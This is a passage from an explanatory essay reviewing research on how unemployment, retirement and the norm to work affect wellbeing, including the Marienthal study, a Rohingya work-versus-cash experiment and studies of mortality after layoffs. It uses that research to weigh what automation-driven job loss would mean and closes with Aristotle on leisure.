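Workers had fought for shorter hours for decades, but the unemployed men of Marienthal did little with their free time. *Marienthal* (1933), by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, calls this unlimited leisure a "tragic gift". It quotes one man who described part of his morning with the words "In the meantime, midday comes around." Villagers borrowed about half as many library books in 1931 as in 1929, although the library had stopped charging for loans. Women who had lost factory jobs still had a household to run, which kept some order in their days, but many missed the factory. One said she would be overjoyed to go back, and not only for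 the money, because "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive."

The villagers were also very poor. The families the researchers judged to be coping best had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, while the most apathetic had 19. The closure took away the wage and the latent benefits at the same time, so nobody could tell from Marienthal alone which loss did more harm. The psychologists Hoare and Machin add that Jahoda relied on what people who had lost their jobs said about their past working lives. She did not measure the same people before, during and after unemployment.

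### Poverty or the loss of work?

David Fryer, another psychologist, argued in 1986 that unemployment harms people mainly through poverty, which takes away their control over their future. Someone who does not know whether she can pay next month's rent cannot sign up for a course, plan a visit to her sister or accept an invitation that she would have to return. On this view, the days in Marienthal lost their structure because people were too poor to plan anything.

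Fryer's theory implies that, if work became optional, a secure and adequate income floor would remove most of the harm of having no job, while Jahoda's implies that much of the harm would remain.

Creed and Macintyre (2001), in *The relative effects of deprivation of the latent and manifest benefits*, tested both theories on 248 unemployed people in Australia. They asked participants how much they worried about money, how much of each latent benefit they had, and how they felt. Financial strain was the best predictor of wellbeing, as Fryer would expect. But the latent benefits also helped to predict it, especially status, followed by time structure and shared purpose.

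Paul and colleagues later combined 106 studies of the same kind. The first column of figures below shows how much more of each benefit employed people reported than unemployed people did, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. A gap of 0.94 means the average employed person reported more status than about 83% of the unemployed. The second column shows how strongly each benefit was associated with mental health, with the other five held constant.

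| Benefit | Gap between employed and unemployed | Link with mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Pay (less financial strain) | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Money has the strongest link to mental health of any single benefit, which Jahoda did not expect in a modern welfare state. Multiplying the two columns roughly estimates how much each benefit contributes to the mental health gap between people with and without jobs. Money contributes 0.15 and the five latent benefits together contribute 0.32, so money accounts for just under a third of the total.

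That calculation assumes that a lack of these benefits makes people unhappy. The effect could run the other way, since a depressed person is likely to feel that her days are empty and that her neighbors look down on her. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so they cannot show which causes the other. The six benefits together explained only 19% of the differences in mental health between people.

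Aitken, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Work*, combined 90 sources covering 69,723 people and also concluded that both theories are partly right. They found that money was especially closely tied to life satisfaction. The six benefits other than activity could account for all of the difference in distress between employed and unemployed people, but only part of the difference in life satisfaction. Unemployment therefore seems to lower life satisfaction in some way that neither theory covers.

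### Work against cash in a refugee camp

Researchers can separate the effect of a job from the effect of its pay by giving one group money and another group a job that pays the same. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment of this kind in camps in southern Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees, members of a Muslim minority who fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar in 2017. Much like the asylum seeker in the earlier table, the refugees receive support but may not legally take a job, though their rations do not cover all their needs. Only 11% of the sample had worked in the previous month, and 78% had symptoms of depression.

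The researchers recruited 745 people aged 18 to 45, about a third of them women, in 149 blocks of the camps. They randomly assigned each block to one of three arms for eight weeks. In the control arm, participants got 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering a five-minute survey. In the cash arm, they got 450 taka a week (about $5.30) for the same survey. In the work arm, they got a job that paid 150 taka a day for an average of three days a week, or 450 taka a week. This was more than twice participants' average savings of 195 taka.

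Four times each working day, the workers walked around their block and marked on picture sheets what fifteen of their neighbors were doing, such as napping, praying or sitting at a tea stall. The work took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told them that aid organizations needed accurate information to plan their services. Each week, at least 98% of the workers completed their sheets.

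The researchers then compared the groups on an index of seven measures: depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability. Work raised the index by 0.21 over the control group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance, but the difference between work and cash is much too large to be explained that way. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers, compared with 0.15 in a separate trial that gave Rohingya mothers a year of counseling. The workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests than people who got only cash.

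Life satisfaction was the exception, rising significantly in both the cash arm and the work arm. This fits Aitken and colleagues' finding that money matters particularly for how people judge their lives.

The result supports Jahoda, but it doesn't refute Fryer. His theory is about being able to plan for the future, and eight weekly payments of $5.30 did not give the refugees that ability. A secure income for life might have helped them much more.

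#### Would they work for nothing?

People can easily say that they would work for nothing, so the researchers made a job offer depend on the workers' answers. After the eight weeks, they offered the workers one more week, explaining that they could no longer pay everyone the old wage. Each worker went down a list of possible wages and said which ones he or she would accept. The researchers then drew a wage at random. Workers who had accepted that wage got the job at that pay, and the rest got no job.

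With this method, nobody gains by exaggerating. Suppose a woman would do the work for 50 taka but says she wants 100. If the draw is 75, she loses a job she would have been glad to have. If the draw is 120, she gets 120, the same as if she had told the truth.

The researchers also let workers who would accept a wage of zero choose to skip the work and earn up to 200 taka, about $2.50, by answering a short survey at the end of the week. About 70% of all the workers were willing to work for nothing, and about 55% would do so even if it meant giving up the 200 taka. The paper's abstract gives the share willing to give up cash as 66%. Nearly everyone who had expressed interest then did the week's work.

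Some people may have hoped that the extra week would lead to a real job. To test this, Hussam and colleagues gave a random half of the participants a certificate to show future employers. The certificate made no difference to their wellbeing. Six weeks after the experiment, the workers were also no more likely to have or expect a job than people who had received only cash. The researchers still can't rule out that the work made people hopeful.

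#### What made the difference

The experiment supports Jahoda's general idea more than her list. A random group of workers received a calendar of their working days in advance, while the rest learned their schedule week by week, and both groups did equally well. Social contact hardly changed, perhaps because the refugees already talked to about 14 adults a day. People who had been idle before the job gained no more from it than those who had been busy.

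The largest clue was how participants ranked their own value to their family, on a scale where the person who brought the most value was a 10. Men who worked ranked themselves higher than before, while men who received only cash ranked themselves somewhat lower. Women's rankings rose in both groups. Doing the work seems to have mattered as well as having a job, because workers felt worse the longer it had been since their last working day.

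Hussam and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and warn against applying it to other people and jobs. The job was part-time clerical work with a kind employer and a useful aim. The participants were poor, socially conservative refugees whom the law barred from most work. Getting a job may feel like a great distinction where hardly anyone has one. Someone in a rich country who could choose among jobs, courses and clubs would probably gain less from an extra 7.5 hours of paid work. The study is a better guide to the people in the bottom right of the earlier table, who receive an allowance and cannot find work.

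### How much work is enough?

If 7.5 hours of work a week helped the refugees, a small job might be enough for other people too. In *A shorter working week for everyone* (2019), Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues looked for the fewest weekly hours of work that benefit mental health. They used data on nearly 85,000 people from a British survey that returned to the same households every year, covering 2009 to 2018. They compared each person's mental health in years when they worked different hours, so lasting differences between people, such as personality, cannot explain the results.

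The table shows how many points people gained on the GHQ-12 questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36, compared with having no job. "Inactive" people had no job and were not looking for one, usually because they were ill or caring for someone.

| Weekly hours of paid work | Unemployed men | Unemployed women | Inactive men | Inactive women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | 1.11 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Over 16, up to 20 | 1.45 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
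| Over 36, up to 40 | 1.78 | 1.16 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

A job of up to eight hours a week brought unemployed women 80% of the wellbeing gain from a full-time job, and unemployed men a little over 60%. Inactive women gained at least as much from the short job as from the full-time one. Inactive men were the main exception, since their gains were small enough to be due to chance unless they worked more than 32 hours a week.

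Life satisfaction, by contrast, rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale when unemployed men took a job of up to eight hours a week, but it barely changed for women unless they worked 20 to 24 hours. Among people who already had jobs, Kamerāde and colleagues found no number of hours that was clearly best for mental health or life satisfaction.

Daiga Kamerāde and her colleagues conclude that if paid work becomes scarce, society should share it out in much shorter weeks, perhaps even the 15-hour week that Keynes predicted. The University of Cambridge, where some of them work, quotes Kamerāde as saying that this would let everyone have the mental health benefits of a job. Sharing work is a serious alternative to paying people who have none, but the study cannot show that it would succeed.

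The estimates for very small jobs are imprecise, and the true gain for unemployed men could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.0 points. Kamerāde and colleagues also held household income constant, so their estimates apply only when household income doesn't change. A family living on eight hours' pay would fare much worse. An eight-hour week would therefore need an income floor or much higher hourly pay.

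People who work short hours today may also be unusual. *Shorter Working Week and Workers' Well-Being and Mental Health* reports that, in interviews for the same research project, they often said they worked short hours because they wanted freedom and autonomy. Someone who wanted 40 hours a week and got eight might feel very differently. These data also can't show what an eight-hour-a-week job would mean in a country where everyone had one. It might bring less status, but people would no longer see it as half a job.

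### What needs a job and what needs only an activity

Bähr, Batinic and Collischon (2022), in *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 9,303 people in Germany. Among those with jobs, shared purpose, social contact and status hardly varied with working hours, though people who worked longer hours reported more activity and fewer money worries. People seem to get most of the benefits besides pay from having a job at all, which raises the question of whether something other than a job could provide them.

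Money is the simplest of a job's benefits to replace, because an income floor can supply it. Students and homemakers help test whether people can get the latent benefits, such as time structure and shared purpose, without a job. Paul and colleagues found that students had a little less of both than employees, but much more time structure than the unemployed. Homemakers did not differ significantly from employees on any latent benefit, although the studies were few and could have missed a moderate difference. Classes and childcare can apparently structure a day about as well as a job can.

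Paul and colleagues defend Jahoda against this evidence. They argue that education imitates work and prepares people for it, and that many homemakers are on parental leave from a job that still gives them status. This is plausible, but if students and parents get some of their status and purpose from work, they could lose part of it in a society with few jobs.

Social contact may not depend much on having a job. Chan and colleagues cite European surveys in which unemployed people saw friends and family as often as employed people did, and sometimes more often. They went less often to clubs and to social events that cost money, mostly because they were poor. But their friends are often unemployed too, so they may hear less about jobs and about lives unlike their own.

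Shared purpose requires that somebody else want the result. Hussam and colleagues infer that working for an employer gave the task its value, because the refugees could have organized a similar activity themselves and had not. If they had counted their neighbors' naps on their own, nobody would have wanted the results, but doing it for an organization that plans aid was a way to help. Most of the workers were then willing to do the same task unpaid, which suggests that they needed the task and the organization more than the wage. Volunteering can provide both, and Bähr and colleagues mention studies in Germany and Britain in which volunteers gained some of the latent benefits.

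Status is the hardest benefit to supply deliberately because it depends on what other people think, but it does not always require a job. In the studies that Paul and colleagues combined, retired people reported much less social contact and activity than employees, but only 0.16 standard deviations less status. The status gap between unemployed people and employees was 0.94. Neither retired nor unemployed people have a job, so the difference must come largely from how others regard their reasons for not having one.

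### Dull and harmful jobs

Jahoda thought almost any job was better for mental health than unemployment. The strongest evidence against this is *The psychosocial quality of work determines whether employment has benefits for mental health* (2011), in which Peter Butterworth and colleagues followed more than 7,000 people in Australia and rated their jobs on demands, control, security and fair pay. People who moved from unemployment into one of the best jobs gained 3.3 points on a 100-point scale of mental health. Those who moved into one of the worst lost 5.6 points, while those who stayed unemployed lost 1.0.

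Kamerāde's co-author Senhu Wang likewise told Medical Xpress (2019) that jobs with disrespect or insecure contracts do not bring the same benefits. Their own figures only partly support this. Neither a permanent contract nor hourly pay made a significant difference, but each step up the job satisfaction scale was associated with a GHQ-12 score about 0.7 to 0.8 points better. The difference over two steps was therefore larger than the 1.11 points an unemployed man gained from a small job. Some of the link with job satisfaction probably arises because people in a low mood also think badly of their jobs.

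Dull jobs are not necessarily harmful. Hussam and colleagues cite research by Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2021), which found that 94% of workers in occupations that sociologists had described as useless or alienating regarded their work as meaningful. This conflicts with the anthropologist David Graeber's argument that many modern jobs are pointless and that the people who do them know it. Perhaps the workers liked their colleagues, or did not see their work as sociologists did. Lack of control seems to do more harm than dullness. Chan and colleagues report that retirement slightly lowers people's sense of purpose on average, but often raises it for people leaving physically demanding jobs in which they had little say.

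If machines replaced the jobs at the bottom of the Australian scale and the people who held them kept an adequate income, many of those people would probably be better off. People whose jobs were at the top would lose much more, even with the same income.

### What people say about their own work

*The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a national survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 70% of American workers considered paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, 64% to their personal identity, and 81% to their role in the family. Among all adults, 65% agreed that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful.

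When the center asked a similar question in May, 64% of 1,505 adults expected AI to undermine purpose and meaning by replacing people in most tasks, while 36% expected it to free people to find more (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). Respondents had to choose between the two statements, so they could not say that both were partly true.

A person can say that work is very important to her sense of purpose without believing it is irreplaceable. Someone who spends 40 hours a week at a job is likely to find a good deal of purpose there, just as someone who spends those hours raising children finds it at home. When people in 17 rich economies could name any source of meaning in a Pew Research survey, more named family than work, according to RethinkX's *Myth*. RethinkX is a think tank that welcomes the end of mandatory work, so it has a reason to cite that result, but Pew did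 the survey.

Enjoying a job or having chosen it may matter more to workers' satisfaction than purpose does. In a Gallup study covered by Allwork.Space's *Enjoying Your Job Matters More Than Purpose, Global Gallup Study Finds* (2026), people who enjoyed their work, or felt they had chosen it, rated their lives more highly. The link with purpose was weaker worldwide, though it was stronger in India and among the self-employed. For full-time employees, choice mattered slightly more than enjoyment. However, happier people may be more inclined to say they chose their job.

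The Elon University figure of 81% for a worker's role in the family is harder to interpret. It might reflect a latent benefit, like the self-worth that Rohingya men gained from having a job to go to, or it might reflect the rent and groceries that a job pays for, which an income floor could cover. Three quarters of the workers in Jacobs's survey would have given up their job if they could keep its full salary, so money must be a large part of why a job matters to many people. Someone who values her job most for letting her provide for her children could honestly say both that it is very important to her and that she would leave it for the same money.

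## Why the unemployed and the retired fare so differently

Unemployment makes people less satisfied with their lives, damages their mental health and shortens some lives, while most people who retire feel much as they did before. Both groups have lost whatever their job gave them besides pay, so the lack of a job does not seem to do the harm by itself. A society in which machines did most of the work could come to resemble either group, so it matters what causes the difference.

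### After the job ends

People in poor health are more likely to lose their jobs, so a simple comparison of the unemployed with the employed exaggerates the harm of unemployment. To avoid this problem, researchers study factory closures and mass layoffs, which take jobs from healthy and unhealthy workers alike. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter matched employment records from Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after a layoff was 50% to 100% higher than expected, and 20 years later it was still 10% to 15% higher. If the increase lasted for the rest of his life, a man laid off at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

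Plant closures in Denmark had much the same effect. Chan and colleagues report that mortality among workers who lost their jobs was 79% higher in the year of the job loss and 11% higher 20 years later. These workers were also more likely to attempt suicide, and to be hospitalized or die because of traffic accidents, alcohol or mental illness.

The 11% rise is less reassuring than it looks, because the same workers are more likely to die in any given year at 65 than at 45. Suppose 3 in 1,000 would die in an ordinary year at 45. A 79% rise adds between two and three deaths. If 15 in 1,000 would die in an ordinary year at 65, an 11% rise still adds between one and two.

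Stress and bad habits seem to explain part of the harm from losing a job. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015), a study of older Dutch men, found that a firm's sudden closure raised a worker's chance of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points, partly through stress and lifestyle changes. *Losing Heart?* (Black, Devereux and Salvanes, 2012) found that layoffs in Norway harmed the heart health of both men and women, largely because people smoked more afterward.

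Unemployed people's average daily mood is often about the same as employed people's, but only because unemployed people have more free time. When both groups are doing similar things, the long-term unemployed feel sadder, according to research summarized in *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011).

Stolove, Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno (2017) found that many people cope well with losing a job. Four years after the loss, 60% of these resilient people were working again, compared with 33% of those who had become depressed. The researchers conclude that depression kept people out of work, rather than unemployment causing the depression. If so, the long-term unemployed include people whose distress has kept them out of work, and the group's low wellbeing overstates how much losing a job harms the average worker.

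Retirement usually goes better than unemployment. The psychologist Mo Wang followed two American samples of about 1,000 retirees each for *Profiling retirees in the retirement transition and adjustment process* (2007). Chan and colleagues report that about 70% of them showed little change in wellbeing. Another 25% got worse and then recovered, and about 5%, many of whom had left stressful or unhappy jobs, steadily improved. Wang found no group whose wellbeing fell for good, but the samples included only people who lived for at least eight years or so after retiring, which left out anyone who retired sick and died soon afterward.

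Average life satisfaction can also stay steady while many individuals' satisfaction changes. Hetschko and colleagues used a German survey that interviews the same people every year, and found that the life satisfaction of 2,115 people who retired from a job averaged 7.2 out of 10 both before and after, although 31% had become more satisfied and 31% less. Pinquart and Schindler (2007), in *Changes of Life Satisfaction in the Transition to Retirement*, sorted 1,456 German retirees into three groups, and in one of them satisfaction dropped at retirement before leveling off or rising.

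### Whether people chose it

Chan and colleagues think choice is a major reason for the difference. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they want a job and are looking for one, so unemployment is involuntary by definition, while retirement is usually voluntary. Part of the gap therefore comes from how the statistics classify people. When a retired bookkeeper who misses her job starts applying for others, she becomes unemployed, which slightly raises the average contentment of the people still counted as retired.

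Comparisons among retirees avoid this problem. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they were forced out of work, for example by illness, a layoff or the need to care for someone. Chan and colleagues report that studies in several countries have repeatedly found better physical and mental health among people who retired by choice than among those who felt forced out. People who retire to do something else also avoid the steep declines in mental health that often follow retirement forced by an employer or an illness.

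In a study of mothers, wellbeing similarly depended most on whether their situation matched their wishes. Those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst off, even compared with those who worked mainly because they needed the money and would rather have been at home.

This evidence is hard to interpret because the things that force people to retire are bad in themselves. A man who stops working because of heart disease would probably be less happy than his healthy neighbor even if he had kept his job. A layoff at 58 also cuts short the years in which many people save the most. *Truly Satisfied With Your Retirement or Just Resigned?* (2013) cites earlier research in which satisfaction with retirement depended on health, wealth and family as well as on how people left work.

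The studies that Chan and colleagues cite do adjust for health and income, and the gap remains. But these adjustments depend on how well health and income are measured, and changes in health can have large effects. In the German data, each point lost on a ten-point scale of satisfaction with health went with a fall of 0.2 points in life satisfaction. Someone whose health score dropped from 7 to 3 when she became too sick to work would be expected to lose 0.8 points from the change in health alone. Low spirits could also lead people to say that they were forced out, or to rate their health badly.

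A better test would look at people who had no say in when they retired but did not retire because of illness. German law came close to creating such a group by requiring unemployed people on means-tested benefits to retire as soon as they qualified for a public pension. Hetschko and colleagues suspect that such rules affected most of the long-term unemployed people in their data, since 57% of them retired at 61 or 62. The long-term unemployed became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, even though the state had probably made the decision for most of them.

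However, the study included only retirees who said they did not intend to work again, so those studied had already accepted retirement. Wellbeing may therefore depend less on whether people chose to stop working than on whether they still want a job. This would also explain the findings on mothers, whose wellbeing depended on how well their circumstances matched their wishes. If so, someone who loses a job to a machine at 45 and still wants it back could fare badly.

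### The norm to work

Hetschko and colleagues explain their result by the norm to work. They borrow a theory from the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, in which people care about what they consume and how much free time they have, but also about living up to what others expect of someone in their position. Adults of working age should have a job, whereas nobody expects one of a pensioner. If *I* is the satisfaction a person gets from meeting these expectations, then

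*I*(working age, job) = *I*(retirement age, no job) > *I*(working age, no job).

Someone who retires from a job goes from the first of these to the second and should feel no different. Someone who retires from unemployment goes from the third to the second and should feel better, even if she spends her days exactly as before.

The data fit both predictions. The 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years went from an average of 6.1 to 6.5 when they retired, while their household income rose by only about 6%. More than a fifth of them gained over one point, but that subgroup had averaged only 4.3 the year before, and some were probably recovering from a very bad year. The average for the whole group is more reliable because its members were selected for being unemployed, not for being unhappy.

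The gain was clearest among men. Long-term unemployed men gained about 0.4 points compared with similar men who retired from a job. Women gained about as much if they had also been unemployed earlier in their lives, but almost nothing if they had not.

Retirement closed only about a third of the gap in life satisfaction between the two groups, apparently because much of the gap existed before the unemployment. Hetschko and colleagues looked separately at 258 people who still had a job three years before they retired and then lost it. While still working, these people averaged 6.3, compared with 7.3 for those who worked until retirement. Some may have seen the layoff coming, and others may have had worse jobs or worse health. When the researchers compared people with their own earlier working years, the last spell of unemployment lowered life satisfaction by 0.3 points for men and slightly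 less for women, and both men and women recovered this loss after retiring.

The researchers draw the strong conclusion from this that the unemployed stay unhappy solely because they fail to meet the norm. They argue that retirement gives people no new routine or colleagues, so a lack of routine and company cannot be the cause. That contradicts much of Marie Jahoda's list of what a job provides, though it is consistent with her view of status.

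"Solely" goes too far, because retirement changes more than other people's expectations. A pension lasts for life, while an unemployed person may worry about losing benefits. German rules had already eased one such worry for many of these people, since for most of the period unemployed people could draw benefits from the age of 58 without having to accept job offers. Still, retirement can free people from worrying about whether their income will last, which is a benefit separate from how others see them.

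*Why Life Gets Better After Age 50, for Some* (van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to isolating the norm. It compared people over 50 in ten European countries, where the earliest age for a public pension varies by country and year of birth. It found that the norm harmed the mental wellbeing of unemployed men about as much as losing a wife would, and that the harm eased as other people their age retired. Chan and colleagues estimated that depression fell by 23% once people passed the early retirement age, with no significant rise in government payments or social activity. Knowing they can claim a pension may comfort people before they receive any money, so even this study may not completely separate the norm from security.

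If the norm causes the harm, unemployment should hurt less where it is common, because unemployed people there have less need to justify being out of work. Studies in Britain, Australia, South Africa and Germany have found that the wellbeing gap between people with and without jobs is smaller in regions with high unemployment. In Switzerland, the gap was smaller in regions where fewer people voted to cut unemployment benefits, which suggests a weaker work ethic there. Chan and colleagues add that unemployment hurts people less when their partner or other adults in the household are also out of work.

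However, the wellbeing gap between employed and unemployed people can narrow either because the unemployed feel better or because the employed feel worse. Employed people sometimes do feel worse when many people around them are out of work, perhaps because they fear for their own jobs or dare not leave bad ones. High unemployment also puts more ordinary, healthy people out of work, which raises the average wellbeing of the unemployed without making any of them feel better.

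Chan and colleagues mention in a footnote that job loss raises mortality more where local unemployment is high. Unemployed people may feel less ashamed where many others are out of work, yet their risk of dying may rise more, presumably because they have less chance of finding another job.

The differences between men and women fit the social norm explanation better. In most studies, losing work harms men's mental health more than women's. In Germany, living with a partner made unemployment worse for men and easier for women, as one would expect where people see men as the breadwinners.

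### Money and security

Most retirees don't lose much income. In the German survey, household income, adjusted for household size, fell by only about 3% when people retired from a job. The long-term unemployed were living on almost 40% less than people who were still working. A pension also guarantees older people a minimum income.

If money and security matter most, unemployment should do less harm where governments support the unemployed well. *Job loss, wealth and depression during the great recession* (2014), by Carlos Riumallo-Herl and colleagues, followed workers aged 50 to 64 in the United States and 13 European countries from 2006 to 2010. When a firm closed unexpectedly, its workers' depression scores rose by 28.2% in the United States and by 7.5% in Europe. Americans who had been poorer before the recession became more depressed than wealthier ones, but in Europe earlier wealth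 made no difference. Riumallo-Herl argues in *Stronger welfare policies meant that older workers who lost their jobs* that Europe's more generous unemployment support spared people from having to draw on their own savings.

This is suggestive, but the American figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 48%. When the researchers counted every kind of job loss, the scores rose by similar amounts, 4.8% in the United States and 3.4% in Europe. An earlier study, listed in the review *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, used data from 1994 to 2002 from the same American survey and found no link between business closures and depressive symptoms. The economy was booming for most of those years, so workers whose firms had closed could more easily find another job.

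Studies of savings have also had mixed results. According to the review *Wealth and depression*, one study found that only Americans with below-median savings, not counting their homes, remained more depressed four and six years after losing a job. Another linked wealth to depression after job loss among white people but not among African Americans, and a third found no link.

Besides benefits, America and Europe differ in their attitudes to work, and many Americans lose their health insurance when they lose their job. Chan and colleagues therefore put more weight on comparisons between American states, which set their own unemployment benefits. Where benefits were more generous, unemployment raised the risk of suicide less and worsened people's ratings of their own health less.

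The evidence on deaths is the hardest to reconcile with this explanation. The Danish figures of 79% and 11% fall within the Pennsylvania ranges of 50% to 100% and 10% to 15%, even though Denmark has one of the world's more generous welfare states and Chan and colleagues suggest that job loss might kill more people in countries with weaker ones. The two studies covered different workers in different decades, so comparing them can't settle whether Danish benefits prevented deaths, but it gives no sign that they did.

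Security may matter more than the amount of money. Some studies find that people who lose a job remain less satisfied for years after they find a new one, which researchers call scarring. A recent American study disputes this, while a German one that used the same methods found that the effect lasted at least five years. Hetschko and colleagues cite evidence that scarring is really a fear of losing the next job, since it disappears when researchers control for that fear. Retirees have no next job to lose. *The Impact of Economic Recessions on Depression, Anxiety, and Trauma-Related Disorders*, another review, reports two studies of 13 European countries in which retirement protected people against depressive symptoms during a recession. Blue-collar workers in the hardest-hit regions benefited most.

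The closest example of a whole industry shutting down with good support for its workers is car manufacturing in Australia. Ford, General Motors and Toyota announced in 2013 and 2014 that they would stop making cars there, and their last plants closed in October 2017. About 14,000 people lost their jobs. *Worker Impacts from the Shutdown of a National Manufacturing Industry* (Abayasekara, de New and Johnston, 2025) uses tax and health records to compare blue-collar car workers with people in the same occupations in other manufacturing and in construction.

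After the closures, salary income fell by 44% and employment by 11 percentage points among older, less skilled workers, and the losses for car workers as a whole lasted at least five years. Yet the use of mental health care did not rise, although earlier studies of plant closures had generally found worse mental health. Workers typically received A$80,000 to A$117,000 in severance pay and could use counseling and retraining that began years before the plants shut. The researchers think this support may explain the result. They also suggest that people felt less stigma because everyone lost their job together and for a reason the whole country understood.

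The Australian case therefore fits both the norm and the money explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. It also provides no evidence about life satisfaction. Older factory workers may be reluctant to see a psychologist, so many could have been miserable without appearing in the records.

### The DeepMind review

In a September 2026 review of most of this evidence, Chan and colleagues conclude that three factors decide how well people live without paid work. The first is choice, in which they include both choosing to stop working and keeping control over one's life afterward. The second is whether people have other sources of what a job provides besides pay, such as volunteering. The third is the society they live in, meaning both the norm that people should work and the safety net.

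They conclude that support should arrive quickly, because the harm from job loss begins at once. They also recommend that governments offer several alternatives to ordinary jobs, because some people would thrive on unpaid projects of their own while others would want a boss and a timetable. One alternative is a job provided by the state. In Arab countries, public-sector workers report higher happiness and life satisfaction than private-sector workers, but Chan and colleagues caution that these jobs had unusually good pay and light workloads.

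The review's boldest claim is that payments such as a basic income are "valuable but highly insufficient" for wellbeing. The evidence is weaker than this wording suggests. The review leaves out studies of basic income, partly because most of the people in them still worked. It relies heavily on studies of unemployed people, who lack a secure income as well as a job. Retired people are the largest group in the review with a secure income and no job, and most are satisfied with their lives, even though retirement carries some risk of cognitive decline. A defender of the claim could reply that pensioners are also exempt from the norm to work, and that no payment could give a 40-year-old the same exemption.

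Chan and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They chose which studies to include rather than following a fixed search procedure. Nearly all the evidence comes from modern societies whose attitudes took shape around industrial work, and those attitudes may not last. Their third factor also combines financial support for the unemployed with social respect for them, and a country can provide one without the other.

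### If some people lose their work, or nearly everyone does

The three explanations lead to similar predictions when few people are out of work but very different ones when many are. Suppose a jobless person loses one point of life satisfaction when nearly everyone else has a job. If the norm causes the whole loss and weakens in proportion to the share of adults with jobs, each jobless person's loss falls to half a point when half of adults are jobless and a tenth of a point when nine in ten are. If the loss comes from being forced out of work or from unrelieved poverty, it stays at one point however many others are jobless.

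| Share of adults without work | Average loss across all adults if the norm causes it | Average loss if being pushed out or unrelieved poverty causes it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.90 |

If the norm explanation is right, the middle of the transition would therefore be the worst part. The two columns are almost the same when one adult in ten is out of work, so ordinary unemployment gives little evidence about which is right. The straight-line weakening of the norm is an assumption, and the studies of regional unemployment don't cover any society where anywhere near nine in ten adults have no job.

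Partial displacement, where automation takes only some people's jobs, looks bad under every explanation. Most people would still have jobs and expect others to have them. Chan and colleagues expect this norm of working to last in this case, and expect some of those who keep their jobs to suffer too, from insecurity or guilt. Most of the people who lost their jobs would not have chosen to, and many would keep looking for work. The lost income would be the easiest problem to fix. If one adult in ten were jobless and received 60% of an ordinary wage, a tax of about 7% on the wages of the other nine would cover the cost.

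If nine in ten adults had no job, the same payment would cost the remaining workers more than five times what they earned, so the money would have to come from the owners of the machines. If people received it and trusted that it would continue, most of the harm of being out of work would disappear, according to the financial explanation. If they did not receive it, hardly anyone would have a neighbor with a wage to help them, and more people might die, as the higher mortality among people who lose their jobs in depressed regions suggests.

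If the unemployed fare worse than the retired because they did not choose to stop working, widespread job loss would ease the harm less than under any other explanation. A surgeon replaced by machines at 45 would still want to operate, and it would be little comfort that pilots and lawyers had lost their work too. Her daughter might never train as a surgeon and so would have no career to lose, though she could still want a job she could not get. On this explanation, the worst harm would fall on people who were in mid-career when their work was automated. Offering them early retirement on good terms could spare those who were ready to stop.

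Even a society in which hardly anyone worked might not treat everyone like pensioners. Chan and colleagues note that people often regard retirement as a reward earned over a working life. A 25-year-old who has never had a job has not earned that reward, and how other people regard her may depend on what she does with her days.

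## What free time is for

If machines did most of the production, a full-time worker who stopped working would gain about 40 free hours a week. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about how people should use free time, and surveys now record how people without jobs spend it.

Suppose a woman lives comfortably on a guaranteed minimum income and paints the harbor near her home every morning. A machine can produce a picture of the same harbor in seconds, and everyone who compares the two, including her, prefers the machine's. Whether she is wasting her mornings depends on what free time is for.

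### Rest, idleness and leisure

People use "leisure" to mean different things. An accountant who lies on the sofa on Friday evening is resting, which helps her work again on Monday. A man who stares out of the window all Tuesday because nobody needs him is idle. Someone who plays the cello because she loves it is doing something worthwhile in itself.

Aristotle used the Greek word for leisure, *scholē*, for activity of this last kind. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he wrote that people are busy so that they can have leisure, just as they go to war so that they can live in peace. In the *Politics* he compared amusement to a medicine that helps people recover from effort. He denied that amusement could be the purpose of life, and thought leisure was better spent on music and, above all, the study of timeless truths. He also thought that people had to be trained for leisure, and that the Spartans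 declined after winning an empire because they had learned only how to fight.

In a society without work, people could not justify most of their free time as rest, because they would have no work to recover from. They would have to accept idleness or find activities worth doing for their own sake.

The citizens Aristotle wrote about had leisure because slaves did their work. He remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Automation would remove the objection that his ideal of leisure depends on slavery, but his standard for using free time well would still be hard to meet.

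Aristotle would probably have approved of the painter. He wanted the young to learn drawing partly because it trains the eye for beauty, and he advised citizens against practicing an instrument to a professional standard because professionals play to please an audience rather than to improve themselves. On this view, her mornings are well spent if painting trains her eye, even if a machine paints better, just as an Athenian amateur could benefit from playing the flute less well than a hired player.

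### Hopes and fears about a leisured society

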